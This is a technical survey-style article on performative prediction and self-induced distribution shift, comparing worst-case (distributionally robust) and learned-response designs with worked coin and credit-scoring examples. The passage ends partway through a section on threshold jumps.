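# Modelling self-induced distribution shift as adversarial or as stochastic in AI design

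## How a deployed model changes the data it later sees

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in a machine-learning system's data caused by the system's own outputs. For example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a navigation service sends thousands of drivers leaving a concert down the quickest road, and the road becomes congested. Both models learned from data collected before they were deployed. Standard machine learning does not account for such changes, because it assumes that past and future cases come from one fixed distribution (the probabilities of the various cases and outcomes) and selects the model with the smallest average error on that distribution.

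Designers who give up the assumption disagree about what should replace it. Some take the stochastic approach and treat the world's response as a regular process that they can estimate from data. Others take the adversarial approach and prepare for the worst response they think possible. Some start instead from what the responding people want, and some try to build systems that gain nothing by changing their data.

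### Which shifts count as self-induced

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that predicts car crashes. If it is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy, its data have shifted, but the program did not cause the shift. Their term, auto-induced distributional shift, covers only the changes that the algorithm's behaviour causes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, make the same distinction for a hospital. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the hospital's software, whereas a triage model may itself change who arrives and when.

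The remedy depends on the kind of shift. An engineer whose crash predictor fails in snow can collect winter data and refit the model, and the new version will not affect the snow. With self-induced shift, the new data depend on the model that was running when they were collected, and replacing that model may change the data again. The hospital cannot always tell from its records alone which kind of shift occurred, since ageing and triage can both change the data in the same months.

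A model can change which cases arrive, what becomes of them, or both. The triage model changes which cases arrive but not the link between symptoms and illness (covariate shift). A model that predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted changes the outcome itself, because staff follow up the patients it flags (concept shift). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, observes that the bank has both problems. The bank's interest rates push up defaults, and it could perhaps handle this by predicting default separately for each rate. Its applicants also learn to change their payment patterns to suit the model, which is harder to fix.

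### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

Self-induced distribution shift is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and avoids the crash, so the prediction turns out false. The system has changed its own data as its makers hoped. They see a problem when the change runs against the system's purpose, as when a news recommender built to predict readers' interests changes the readers instead.

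Even when a model's predictions change outcomes for the better, they become harder to score. When a driver heeds a collision warning and avoids a crash, the warning looks like a false alarm in the log. If an engineer refits the model to that log, it will learn that such situations end safely, and the next version will warn less. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) describes how such a model can be interpreted as predicting the risk that would exist if it had not been deployed. Under that interpretation, the collision warning was correct. This is hard to verify, because the log after deployment no longer directly records what would have happened without the warning.

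The collision warning and the forecast that a road will be quick are self-negating predictions, which make their own outcomes less likely. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling, because it makes its outcome more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each. A high predicted risk of readmission triggers extra care, which keeps the patient at home. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The second error is far harder to catch. When extra care prevents readmission, the model appears inaccurate, which gives people a reason to inspect it. But when a patient who could have lived dies because doctors withdrew treatment, the records show that the mortality model was correct.

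### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard mathematical framework for this subject in *Performative Prediction*. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. The name comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called a sentence such as "I apologise" performative because saying it performs an act.

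Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map is a rule D(θ) that gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys the model with those parameters. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Let loss(z; θ) measure how badly the model does on a single case z. The performative risk is then the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

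PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of loss(z; θ)

Most of the difficulty arises because the parameters θ appear in both the loss and the data distribution, so changing θ alters the data as well as the model's fit to it.

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that is already the best fit to the data it induces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two coincide in ordinary machine learning, but when deployment changes the data, a stable point may have a much higher performative risk than the optimum.

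A designer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once, fitting the best model to the resulting data, and seeing whether the two models are the same. The designer cannot check whether a model is optimal this way, because data from one deployment do not in general show how a different model would have performed on the data it would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, liken stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

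The distribution map assumes that the same model always induces the same data, whatever came before it, and it does not represent how long the data take to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in routing, while loan applicants can take years to work out what raises their score under a new credit model. The map also lets the data depend on the model's exact parameters, although most applicants see only a decision or a score. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, for instance by letting the next period's data depend on the current data as well as on the model. More fundamentally, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying many models and collecting the data that each one induced. Doing so would be expensive and in some settings unethical, and it would cover only the models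 deployed. Researchers therefore experiment on simulated responses, often added to a real but static data set.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, consider a coin that lands 1 or 0 and a forecaster who announces a number θ between 0 and 1. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, (z − θ)², where z is the result. In their version, the true response to the forecast is slightly curved, and the forecaster approximates it with a straight line. Suppose for now that the true response is a straight line, so that the coin lands 1 with probability 0.5 + βθ, where β measures how strongly the forecast affects that probability.

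Suppose β = 0.4 and the first forecast is 0.5, which would be right for a fair coin. Announcing 0.5 raises the chance of a 1 to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Under squared error, the best fit to a batch of tosses is the share of 1s, so a forecaster who retrains now announces 0.7. That moves the chance of a 1 to 0.78, the next round moves it to 0.812, and each round closes three fifths of the remaining gap. The process settles at the stable point, where the forecast equals the probability it induces, so θ = 0.5 + 0.4θ and θ = 0.833. At that point the coin lands 1 in 83.3% of tosses, matching the forecast, and the performative risk is 0.833 × 0.167, or 0.139.

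The forecaster can do better. Writing out the expected loss gives

PR(θ) = 0.5 − (1 − β)θ + (1 − 2β)θ²

and with β = 0.4 this falls all the way from θ = 0 to θ = 1. (The formula for the minimum, (1 − β)/(2 − 4β), yields 1.5, which is outside the permitted range, so the best choice is the end of the range.) At θ = 1 the coin lands 1 nine times in ten and the risk is 0.1. The optimal forecast is therefore slightly false. It announces certainty about an event with a probability of 0.9. It is also unstable, since a forecaster who retrained from there would go to 0.9, then to 0.86 and 0.844, and drift back to 0.833.

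Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the gain by splitting performative risk into two parts. One is the loss on the current data, which a designer lowers by learning. The other is the change in loss from moving the data, which they call steering. Raising the prediction from 0.833 to 1 fits the existing tosses less well, so the loss on them rises from 0.139 to 0.167. The coin's bias then shifts in response, and the loss falls to 0.1. Steering therefore lowers the loss by 0.067, more than the 0.028 added by the poorer fit. Whether a system should be allowed to lower its loss this way is a separate question.

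### The same problem in economics

Economists debated this problem long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics could not produce valid forecasts of the economy, because people would act on a forecast that had enough authority and so change the outcome. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty should foresee that too, and so on without end.

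Grunberg and Modigliani replied to this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon replied in the same year. Suppose the outcome depends on the published forecast through a response function, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the function is continuous, at least one forecast comes true after publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the proof as a drawing exercise in which any line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, without lifting the pencil, must meet the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal. For the coin, the line is 0.5 + 0.4θ, and it meets the diagonal at 0.833. This stable point is what Grunberg and Modigliani call a correct public prediction.

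The existence theorem has limited value. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the prediction that the theorem proves to exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. The response to a forecast can also be discontinuous. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the forecast exceeds one half and 1 whenever it falls below. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists, although there is an optimum at one half.

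Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. In the jumping example, if the forecaster picks at random between slightly above and slightly below one half, outcomes will average one half, as forecast. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can learn such calibrated predictions efficiently from data, however abruptly outcomes respond to the forecast, provided that the forecasts change outcomes but not people's recorded features. The same paper shows that, for some responses, a perfectly calibrated forecaster explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the highest performative risk of all the candidates. The older debate was about whether a public forecast could come true, which is a weaker requirement than low risk, as the coin example showed (a risk of 0.139 against 0.1).

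Later economists met the problem in policy. Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart warned that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People now call this Goodhart's law, usually to suggest that somebody is gaming a measure. Performative prediction is broader, as Kehrenberg and colleagues insist, since the drivers who clog the road are not trying to fool anyone.

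*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) makes the argument most relevant to design. The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the equations. Lucas granted that the models of the day forecast well a few quarters ahead. They did so because economists kept refitting them, and that success was no evidence about what a different policy would do. Similarly, a forecaster who only refits the coin each round gets an ever better fit at 0.833 but cannot tell what would happen if they announced 1. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the policy rule, which is close to estimating the distribution map. He thought this feasible where the authorities announce their rules and people understand them, but expected responses to be unsystematic and unpredictable where policy follows no discernible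 pattern.

### What the designer does not know

The coin calculations all treated β as known. A real designer does not know β, and the right forecast depends heavily on it.

| β | Stable point | Risk there | Optimum | Risk there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.357 | 0.230 | 0.389 | 0.228 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 1 | 0.100 |

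A negative β makes the coin self-negating, and retraining from 0.5 then zigzags through 0.3, 0.38 and 0.348 towards 0.357. For modest values of β, the stable point and the optimum are nearly the same, so a designer who only retrains loses little, but at β = 0.4 the two points are far apart.

In stochastic design, the designer treats β as a fixed property of the world and estimates it. In Lin and Zrnic's procedure, the designer announces forecasts drawn at random between 0 and 1, records how the coin lands after each, fits β to the results, and computes the best forecast from the fitted value. In adversarial design, the designer names a set of values that β might take, such as any value from 0 to 0.4, and guards against the worst of them. The labels describe how the designer treats the response, not anyone's motives. A fraudster's response may be easy to estimate if the fraudster has fixed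 habits, while well-meaning drivers may react in ways that no past data would suggest.

The word "adversarial" has other, related meanings. In computer security and image recognition, it usually describes a single input that an attacker has altered as little as possible to change the model's output. Kehrenberg and colleagues count such attacks as an instance of performative prediction, since the inputs change in response to the model. Fybish and Susnjak apply the phrase "adversarial feedback loops" to strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features, despite the effort or expense, to get the outcome they want. Their example is a patient who has no interest in whether a readmission model fails, but exaggerates symptoms so that it will flag the case and the hospital will provide follow-up care.

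In the theory of online learning, the adversary is an imaginary opponent who picks the data round by round, knowing the forecasts so far. In the coin example, the adversary could set β to 0.4 today and −0.4 tomorrow, or follow no rule at all. Theorists usually judge a forecaster in this setting by regret, which is how much more it loses than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Perdomo's 2025 result relies on algorithms from this field, which keep forecasts calibrated on any sequence, including one generated by a fixed but unknown response. A designer who assumes the response is fixed can therefore still use algorithms designed for an adversary.

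The contrast with stochastic design uses "adversarial" in a different sense, to mean the worst case within a set. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, the collection of distributions, responses or costs against which the system should be safe, and chooses the model whose largest loss over that set is smallest. This is called minimax design, or distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) when the set consists of probability distributions near some reference distribution, such as the one in the historical data. No opponent needs to exist, and the set does not change from round to round. For the coin, the set is a range of values for β, and the designer has to decide how wide to make it.

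## The case for designing against the worst case

Suppose the coin forecaster knows only that β, the strength of the coin's response, lies between 0 and 0.4. A forecaster who assumes β is 0.4 announces 1 and expects a risk of 0.1. If the coin ignores forecasts, it lands 1 half the time and the risk is 0.5. A minimax designer instead judges each forecast by its risk under the least favourable β. That β is 0 for forecasts above 0.5 and 0.4 for forecasts below it. The minimax forecast is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 on every toss because 0 and 1 are both 0.5 away.

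This forecast requires no estimate of β, and its risk would still be 0.25 if β were −0.4 or changed from one round to the next. But if β is 0.4, announcing 1 would have a much lower risk of 0.1. A forecaster who could rule out values below 0.2 would do better. The minimax forecast would then be 0.667, and its risk would be at most 0.233, or 0.189 if β were 0.4. The forecast and its guarantee therefore depend heavily on which responses the designer includes in the set.

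### Why designers prepare for the worst

In general, the minimax designer chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max over Q in U of E over z ~ Q of loss(z; θ)

where U is the uncertainty set and Q is any distribution in it. The designer has to say which distributions are possible, but not how likely each one is or why people would behave that way.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the standard objection to optimising for a single assumed distribution instead of the worst case. The true distribution is rarely known, and the chosen decision can be very sensitive to errors in it. Optimisation makes this worse, because someone who compares many options using imperfect estimates tends to pick one whose estimate is too favourable, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The forecaster who announces 1 is exposed to this effect, because 1 is the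 best forecast only if β is at least a third, which is near the top of its range.

A second argument is that averaging over possible responses lets good results in likely cases make up for a disaster in an unlikely one. That suits a firm that deploys many models and can absorb a failure, but a hospital that deploys a single mortality model cannot offset the deaths a bad model causes in its first month. Similarly, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) point out in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* that investors have used robust methods for decades because a rare event can ruin a portfolio.

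Worst-case design also has roots in decision theory. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix. Many prefer the known urn even when the other offers equal or better odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler built a theory around this preference in 1989, in which a person judges each option by the worst of the probabilities they consider possible. Kuhn and colleagues add evidence from insurance markets, brain imaging and rhesus monkeys that aversion to unknown odds is common. A hospital board may reasonably share this aversion, but the evidence does not show that people who act on it get better results.

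### Kullback-Leibler balls and Wasserstein balls

Soyster's 1973 version of robust optimisation protects against the worst single outcome in a set and ignores probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as often too conservative, since it treats a very rare outcome the same as a common one. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) still averages over outcomes but lets the distribution vary. Researchers usually trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them always includes some implausible ones. Later researchers instead used a ball containing every distribution within a fixed distance ρ of the reference distribution. The radius ρ determines how cautious the design is.

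The two most common balls measure distance differently. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a reference distribution P is the average, over cases drawn from Q, of log(Q(z)/P(z)). Within a KL ball, the worst case can change how common each kind of case is, but it cannot include cases that have zero probability under P. If P is the sample of last year's loan applicants, for example, the worst case could make people with unpaid bills twice as common, but it could not add an applicant whose combination of income and open accounts nobody in the sample had.

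The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it moves. A Wasserstein ball therefore lets the cases themselves change. Every applicant's income could rise slightly, or a few incomes could rise a lot. This suits self-induced shift because applicants who respond to a credit model change their features.

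The choice affects what a designer can guarantee. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around a finite sample never contains it, whatever the radius. A Wasserstein ball can, and they show how to set the radius so that it does, at any chosen confidence level. The worst-case loss over the ball is then an upper limit, at that confidence level, on the model's loss on new data. The ball should be small enough to leave out pathological distributions, which would make the design needlessly cautious. The radius can shrink as the sample grows, but this result assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the sample.

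### Why the set has to move with the model

Ordinary DRO uses a fixed reference distribution estimated from past data. Suppose the coin was fair before anyone published forecasts, and the true β is 0.4. Announcing 1 then raises the chance of a 1 to 0.9. A KL ball around the fair coin needs a radius of about 0.37 to include that distribution. A ball that large also includes a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.1, which is the worst case for someone announcing 1 and gives a risk of 0.9. The designer therefore announces 0.5, and would do so at any radius, because the ball is symmetrical around the fair coin.

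A fixed set does not specify which distribution each model induces. It therefore pairs the forecast of 1 with a coin that almost always lands 0, even though announcing 1 would never produce that coin. Widening the set only adds more such pairings. For this reason, Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, reject ordinary DRO for this problem and let the set depend on the model's parameters.

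To design against the worst case, a designer with a response model can predict the data that each candidate model would induce and draw a ball around each prediction. Without a response model, the designer can deploy a model, draw a ball around the resulting data, retrain against the worst case in that ball, and repeat.

### A ball around each predicted response

Xue and Sun design against the worst case. They start from a nominal map D(θ), the designer's best guess at the distribution map. Their uncertainty set contains every map whose distribution, for every θ, has a KL divergence of at most ρ from D(θ). The robust performative risk of a model is its highest expected loss under any map in the set, and the robust optimum is the model that minimizes this risk.

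A model's robust risk is the maximum of its performative risks over all the maps in the set. If the true map is in the set, the model's true performative risk is therefore at most its robust risk, which gives the designer an upper limit before deploying anything.

For the coin, take β = 0.4 as the nominal map and ρ = 0.044. Announcing 1 gives a nominal chance of 0.9, which can fall to 0.8 within the ball, so the robust risk is 0.2. Announcing 1 is still the forecaster's best choice. Once ρ passes about 0.09, the chance can fall below 0.75 and the robust risk of announcing 1 exceeds 0.25, so a slight increase in caution near that radius moves the robust optimum from 1 to 0.5.

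Searching through every distribution in a ball looks impossible, since there are infinitely many. A known result from DRO replaces the search with a choice of one extra number, μ:

robust risk(θ) = min over μ ≥ 0 of { μ log E over z ~ D(θ) of exp(loss(z; θ)/μ) + μρ }

The exponential gives large losses extra weight, especially when μ is small. The worst distribution in the ball is the nominal one with each case's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(loss/μ). In the coin example with ρ = 0.044, the best μ is 1.23. The factor for a wrong forecast (a loss of 1) is then 2.25 times the factor for a right one (a loss of 0), which raises the probability of being wrong from 0.1 to 0.2.

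The formula suggests alternating between two steps. The designer first fixes μ and finds the best θ, which is an ordinary search for a performative optimum with exp(loss/μ) in place of the loss. The designer then fixes θ and finds the best μ, which is a simple one-dimensional problem. A designer can also skip the second step, set α = 1/μ by hand, and minimise the average of exp(α × loss), which Xue and Sun call tilted performative risk. An α close to zero gives back the ordinary problem, and a larger α corresponds to a larger radius.

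Both versions need the nominal map, so this kind of robustness requires some theory of behaviour, though the theory may be wrong within limits that the designer sets. Some error is unavoidable because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, modelling the map mathematically from samples introduces estimation error.

#### What the robust optimum gives up

Xue and Sun give a small example of how robustness changes the solution. The data z follow a normal distribution with mean a₁θ + a₀ and variance σ², the loss is θz, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The robust risk equals the ordinary risk plus √(2ρσ²) × |θ|. The added term is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the parameter. Statisticians routinely use such penalties to keep models simple. Here it pulls θ towards zero, where the data cannot affect the loss.

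With a₀, a₁ and σ all equal to 1 and ρ = 0.08, the ordinary optimum is θ = −0.5 and the robust optimum is θ = −0.3. If the nominal map is right, their risks are −0.25 and −0.21 (a negative risk is a gain), so the robust choice raises risk by 0.04. In the worst case, their risks are −0.05 and −0.09, so the robust choice lowers risk by 0.04. Which is better depends on how much the designer trusts the map. Xue and Sun add that the worst-case reduction in risk grows without limit as a₁ approaches zero, but that would require θ to leave the range they set for it.

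Xue and Sun also bound the excess risk, meaning how much worse a model does than the true performative optimum. For the ordinary optimum, the bound depends on the nominal map's largest error at any θ, including models that nobody would deploy. For the robust optimum, if the uncertainty set contains the true map, the bound is of the order of the square root of the product of ρ and the variance of the losses at the true optimum. The bounds therefore favour the robust optimum when the nominal map is badly wrong about models that nobody would deploy. But these are upper limits, and Xue and Sun acknowledge that they may not be tight.

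#### Choosing the radius

The designer still has to choose the radius ρ, and Xue and Sun offer two methods. In the first, the designer lists the maps that the system should withstand, fits the robust model for each candidate radius, and measures how far the listed maps lie from the nominal map at that model. The designer then chooses the smallest radius that covers all the listed maps. In the second, the designer collects a small sample from the setting of interest and chooses the radius whose model performs best on it.

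Without such a sample, the designer has to choose the radius from a prior belief. If the designer wants to protect a minority that makes up at least a fifth of the population, a radius of −log(0.2), or 1.61, is enough, because the minority's distribution cannot be further than that from the population's. Xue and Sun warn that a radius chosen this way may be too conservative.

#### The credit-scoring experiment

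To test the method, Xue and Sun used 14,878 real credit records and simulated how applicants respond to the model. A logistic model predicts default from nine features, three of which applicants can alter. Each applicant shifts each of those three by ε, the strength of the response, times the model's weight on that feature. The shift makes default look less likely, but the applicant's actual chance of repaying stays the same. The designer assumes ε = 0.5, while the true value varies around that, over a range as wide as 0 to 1. The results are averaged over 30 trials according to the main text, but 10 according to an appendix.

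As the radius ρ increased, the robust model's risk became more even across the true values of ε. Its worst-case advantage over the ordinary optimum was larger when the true strength could stray further from 0.5. Small to moderate radii helped, but at large radii the ordinary optimum was better. The calibrated radii were not the best ones, but their performance was reasonably close to the best, especially when the range of true strengths was wide.

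In a second experiment on the same data, the designer had seen the responses to only three deployments. These showed how two features respond but not how the other seven do, so the designer assumed that those seven did not respond. When that assumption was correct, the non-robust optimum had the lower risk, almost by definition, because it minimises the risk under the assumed map. When the seven features responded moderately or strongly, the tilted version had the lower worst-case risk.

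In the first experiment, the model with ρ = 0.04 also made fewer classification errors than the ordinary optimum at every true strength from 0 to 1, including 0.5, the strength the designer had assumed. Both models minimised a smooth stand-in for the error rate, so the model that did best on the stand-in did not necessarily make the fewest errors. Part of the benefit therefore did not come from guarding against a wrong response model.

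Xue and Sun's experiment also departs from their theory by treating the applicants' features as normally distributed when estimating the KL divergence between the assumed and true responses. Without this approximation, the divergence would generally be infinite, because two finite samples shifted by different amounts generally share no points. The guarantee in this experiment therefore depends on the approximation. Xue and Sun suggest a natural next step, a version using Wasserstein distance, which would avoid this problem.

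### Retraining against the worst case

A designer with no response model can retrain with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) on the data each deployment brings. Peet-Pare and colleagues proposed this to protect minorities. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can achieve a low average loss by fitting the majority well and everyone else poorly. DRO puts more weight on the cases with high losses, so the designer does not need to know who is in which group.

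They tested it on artificial data in which 80% of cases came from one group and 20% from another, and no linear model could classify both well. People again shifted their features in response to the model. After 30 rounds at a response strength of 0.5, ordinary retraining correctly classified 90% of the majority and 54% of the minority, while robust retraining correctly classified 74% and 66%. Overall accuracy was 84% with ordinary retraining and 73% with robust retraining. Whether the robust result is fairer is a moral question, and the example made the conflict between the groups unavoidable. Xue and Sun found the same pattern with their tilted method.

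Peet-Pare and colleagues also proved that robust retraining converges to a stable point if the response is weak enough. Their proof assumes that the worst distribution in the ball changes smoothly as the model changes. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this assumption unrealistic. They use Wasserstein balls instead, and show that for a class of problems that includes the credit model, robust retraining is the same as ordinary retraining with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The penalty makes the model change less with each new batch of data, so retraining converges faster and can converge under stronger responses. In their credit simulations, with 200 training cases, robustness consistently helped when applicants responded strongly but made little difference when they responded weakly.

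Adding a penalty can speed up convergence but lead to a worse model. If the coin forecaster adds a penalty of θ²/4 and β is 0.4, each round closes 68% of the remaining gap instead of 60%. But the process settles at 0.588, where the risk is 0.216, compared with 0.139 at the ordinary stable point.

#### The worst-case step and the update

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, make the worst case explicit in each round. After deploying a model, the designer collects a sample. For each observed case ξ, they look for the altered case ζ that maximises

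loss(θ; ζ) − λ(θ) × ‖ξ − ζ‖²

An altered case may be worse for the model, but it incurs a penalty that rises with the square of its distance from the real one. The penalty's weight, λ, replaces the radius. A high λ keeps altered cases close to the data, as a small ball would, and λ may also vary with the model. The designer then updates the model, either by refitting it fully to the altered cases or by taking one small step in the direction that lowers its average loss on them. The designer deploys the new model, people respond, and the next round starts from their data.

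The process converges to a unique stable point under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining. A small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. The loss must curve upwards strongly enough in θ for each refit to have a single solution, and its slopes must not change abruptly. Each altered case ζ must also be a unique, well-defined maximum that moves little when the model changes. Otherwise, the imagined worst case could keep the process from settling even if real people did not respond at all. For many losses this requires a high λ, so the proof covers only limited caution. If the designer finds each ζ only approximately, the model ends up only near the stable point.

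Wang and colleagues also bound the distance between the stable point and the optimum by 2εL/γ, and the gap in risk by 2(εL)²/γ. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, L is how fast the worst-case loss can change with the data, and γ is the curvature of the loss. Both bounds shrink to zero as the response weakens. The researchers attribute the gap to retraining, which fits the current data without anticipating the next shift. However, the optimum in these bounds is the best model under the robust objective, which may not be the model with the lowest true performative risk.

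Their simulations used the same credit data, again with three features that applicants could alter. Full refitting settled within 20 rounds at every response strength they tried, and within two or three rounds when the response was weak. The one-step version was slower, and at the highest strength it eventually oscillated within a small region. Ordinary training was the most accurate when applicants did not respond, but both their method and a KL version were more accurate after applicants had adapted, at every positive strength they tested.

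The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' robust model even rose as applicants responded more strongly. They attribute this to the model pushing applicants into positions where a linear rule could separate them more easily. If so, part of the gain came from steering applicants rather than withstanding their response. The training data also contained added disturbances, which favours a method built to withstand them.

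### When the set misses the true response

Critics of worst-case design object that the guarantee holds only if the set of distributions contains the true one, and the designer has to choose the set without knowing the true distribution. Xue and Sun offer a partial reply. When the true distribution lies outside the ball, their bound on excess risk gains a term that grows with the distance from the true distribution to the nearest one in the ball, so a near miss weakens the guarantee but does not destroy it. The term also scales with the largest possible loss, so the bound offers little reassurance where a single failure can be catastrophic.

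The guarantee depends on how far the deployed model shifts the data distribution, so it is partly testable. Once the model is in use, the designer can compare its loss with the guaranteed limit, and a clear breach shows that the set of distributions was too small. That evidence comes too late for a designer whose main fear was one bad deployment.

Feedback can also enlarge a small modelling error. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are ranges of outcomes meant to contain the truth with a chosen frequency. Its proof uses two coins like the one above, whose chances of landing 1 differ by a small amount δ at every forecast. Their stable points differ by δ/(1 − L), where L plays the role of β. With β = 0.4, a difference of 0.05 moves the stable point from 0.833 to 0.917, and the multiplier grows without limit as L approaches 1. The two coins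 are hard to tell apart with limited data, yet a prediction set that is valid at one stable point can fail at the other. A designer who sizes the set by the error in the map alone may therefore make it too small for the stable point that retraining reaches.

A wider set is the natural remedy, but every method is limited by not knowing how people will respond. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a learner who knows only that the parameters of the distribution map lie within certain intervals. The learner's error bound includes a term proportional to the total length of those intervals. More data from the training distribution cannot remove this term, because the data don't show where in the intervals the true parameters lie. For any learning algorithm, some combination of distribution and parameters makes the excess risk large at least half the time. These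 results support the worst-case designer's claim that the uncertainty is real and that a larger data set will not remove it. They also mean that designers can safely shrink the set only by finding out how people respond.

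## The case for learning how the data respond

A coin forecaster who prepares for any β between 0 and 0.4 announces 0.5 and loses 0.25 on every toss. Suppose the forecaster first spends 1,000 tosses announcing numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, the average loss on those tosses is slightly higher, at 0.267, but the forecaster can use them to estimate β to within about 0.05. That is precise enough to show that announcing 1 is best. Doing so lowers the average loss to 0.1, which makes up for the extra loss during the experiment in a little over 110 tosses.

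Designers who favour this approach think that most real responses are regular in the same way. Loan applicants have similar reasons to change the same few features, and drivers who see the same estimate tend to take the same road. A designer who measures such a response can exploit it, and avoids sacrificing performance to guard against responses that never come. But if β turns out to be 0, the designer loses 0.333 per toss during the experiment and learns only that 0.5 was the best forecast all along.

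### What plain retraining achieves

The simplest way to deal with a regular response is to retrain on whatever data the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges when the response is weak enough, and their theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits the response: changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε in Wasserstein distance. The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, so a large γ means that each batch of data has a sharply defined best model. The smoothness β_s (unrelated to the coin's β) is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. If

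ε < γ/β_s

then retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model.

To see why, take two models a distance r apart. The data they induce differ by at most εr, and a difference of that size moves the best fit by at most β_s/γ times as much. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ_s/γ, which the condition keeps below 1. The gap to the stable point is multiplied by at most the same factor every round, which is called a linear rate. For the coin with β = 0.4, γ and β_s are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so each round leaves 40% of the gap.

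Perdomo and colleagues showed that every condition is needed by constructing cases in which retraining never settles because the loss is not strongly convex, because it is not smooth, or because ε exceeds γ/β_s. The need for strong convexity is surprising, since in ordinary machine learning it only speeds up training. Here, when the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit a long way, so retraining can fail however weak the response is. The usual losses for linear and logistic regression are not strongly convex unless the designer adds a penalty on large parameters, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their credit-scoring simulation. With the penalty, retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded very strongly.

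Convergence is of little use if the stable point is a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of the performative optimum, where L_z is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the coin, L_z is 1. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and the true distance is 0.007. At β = 0.4, the bound is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.167. A bound of 0.4 barely constrains a forecast that has to lie between 0 and 1. The argument for plain retraining is therefore strong when people respond weakly, but a designer who expects a strong response needs a better method.

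### Jumps and outside drift

The sensitivity condition rules out sudden jumps, but institutions create them whenever they act on a cutoff. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports that in Wisconsin's public schools, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

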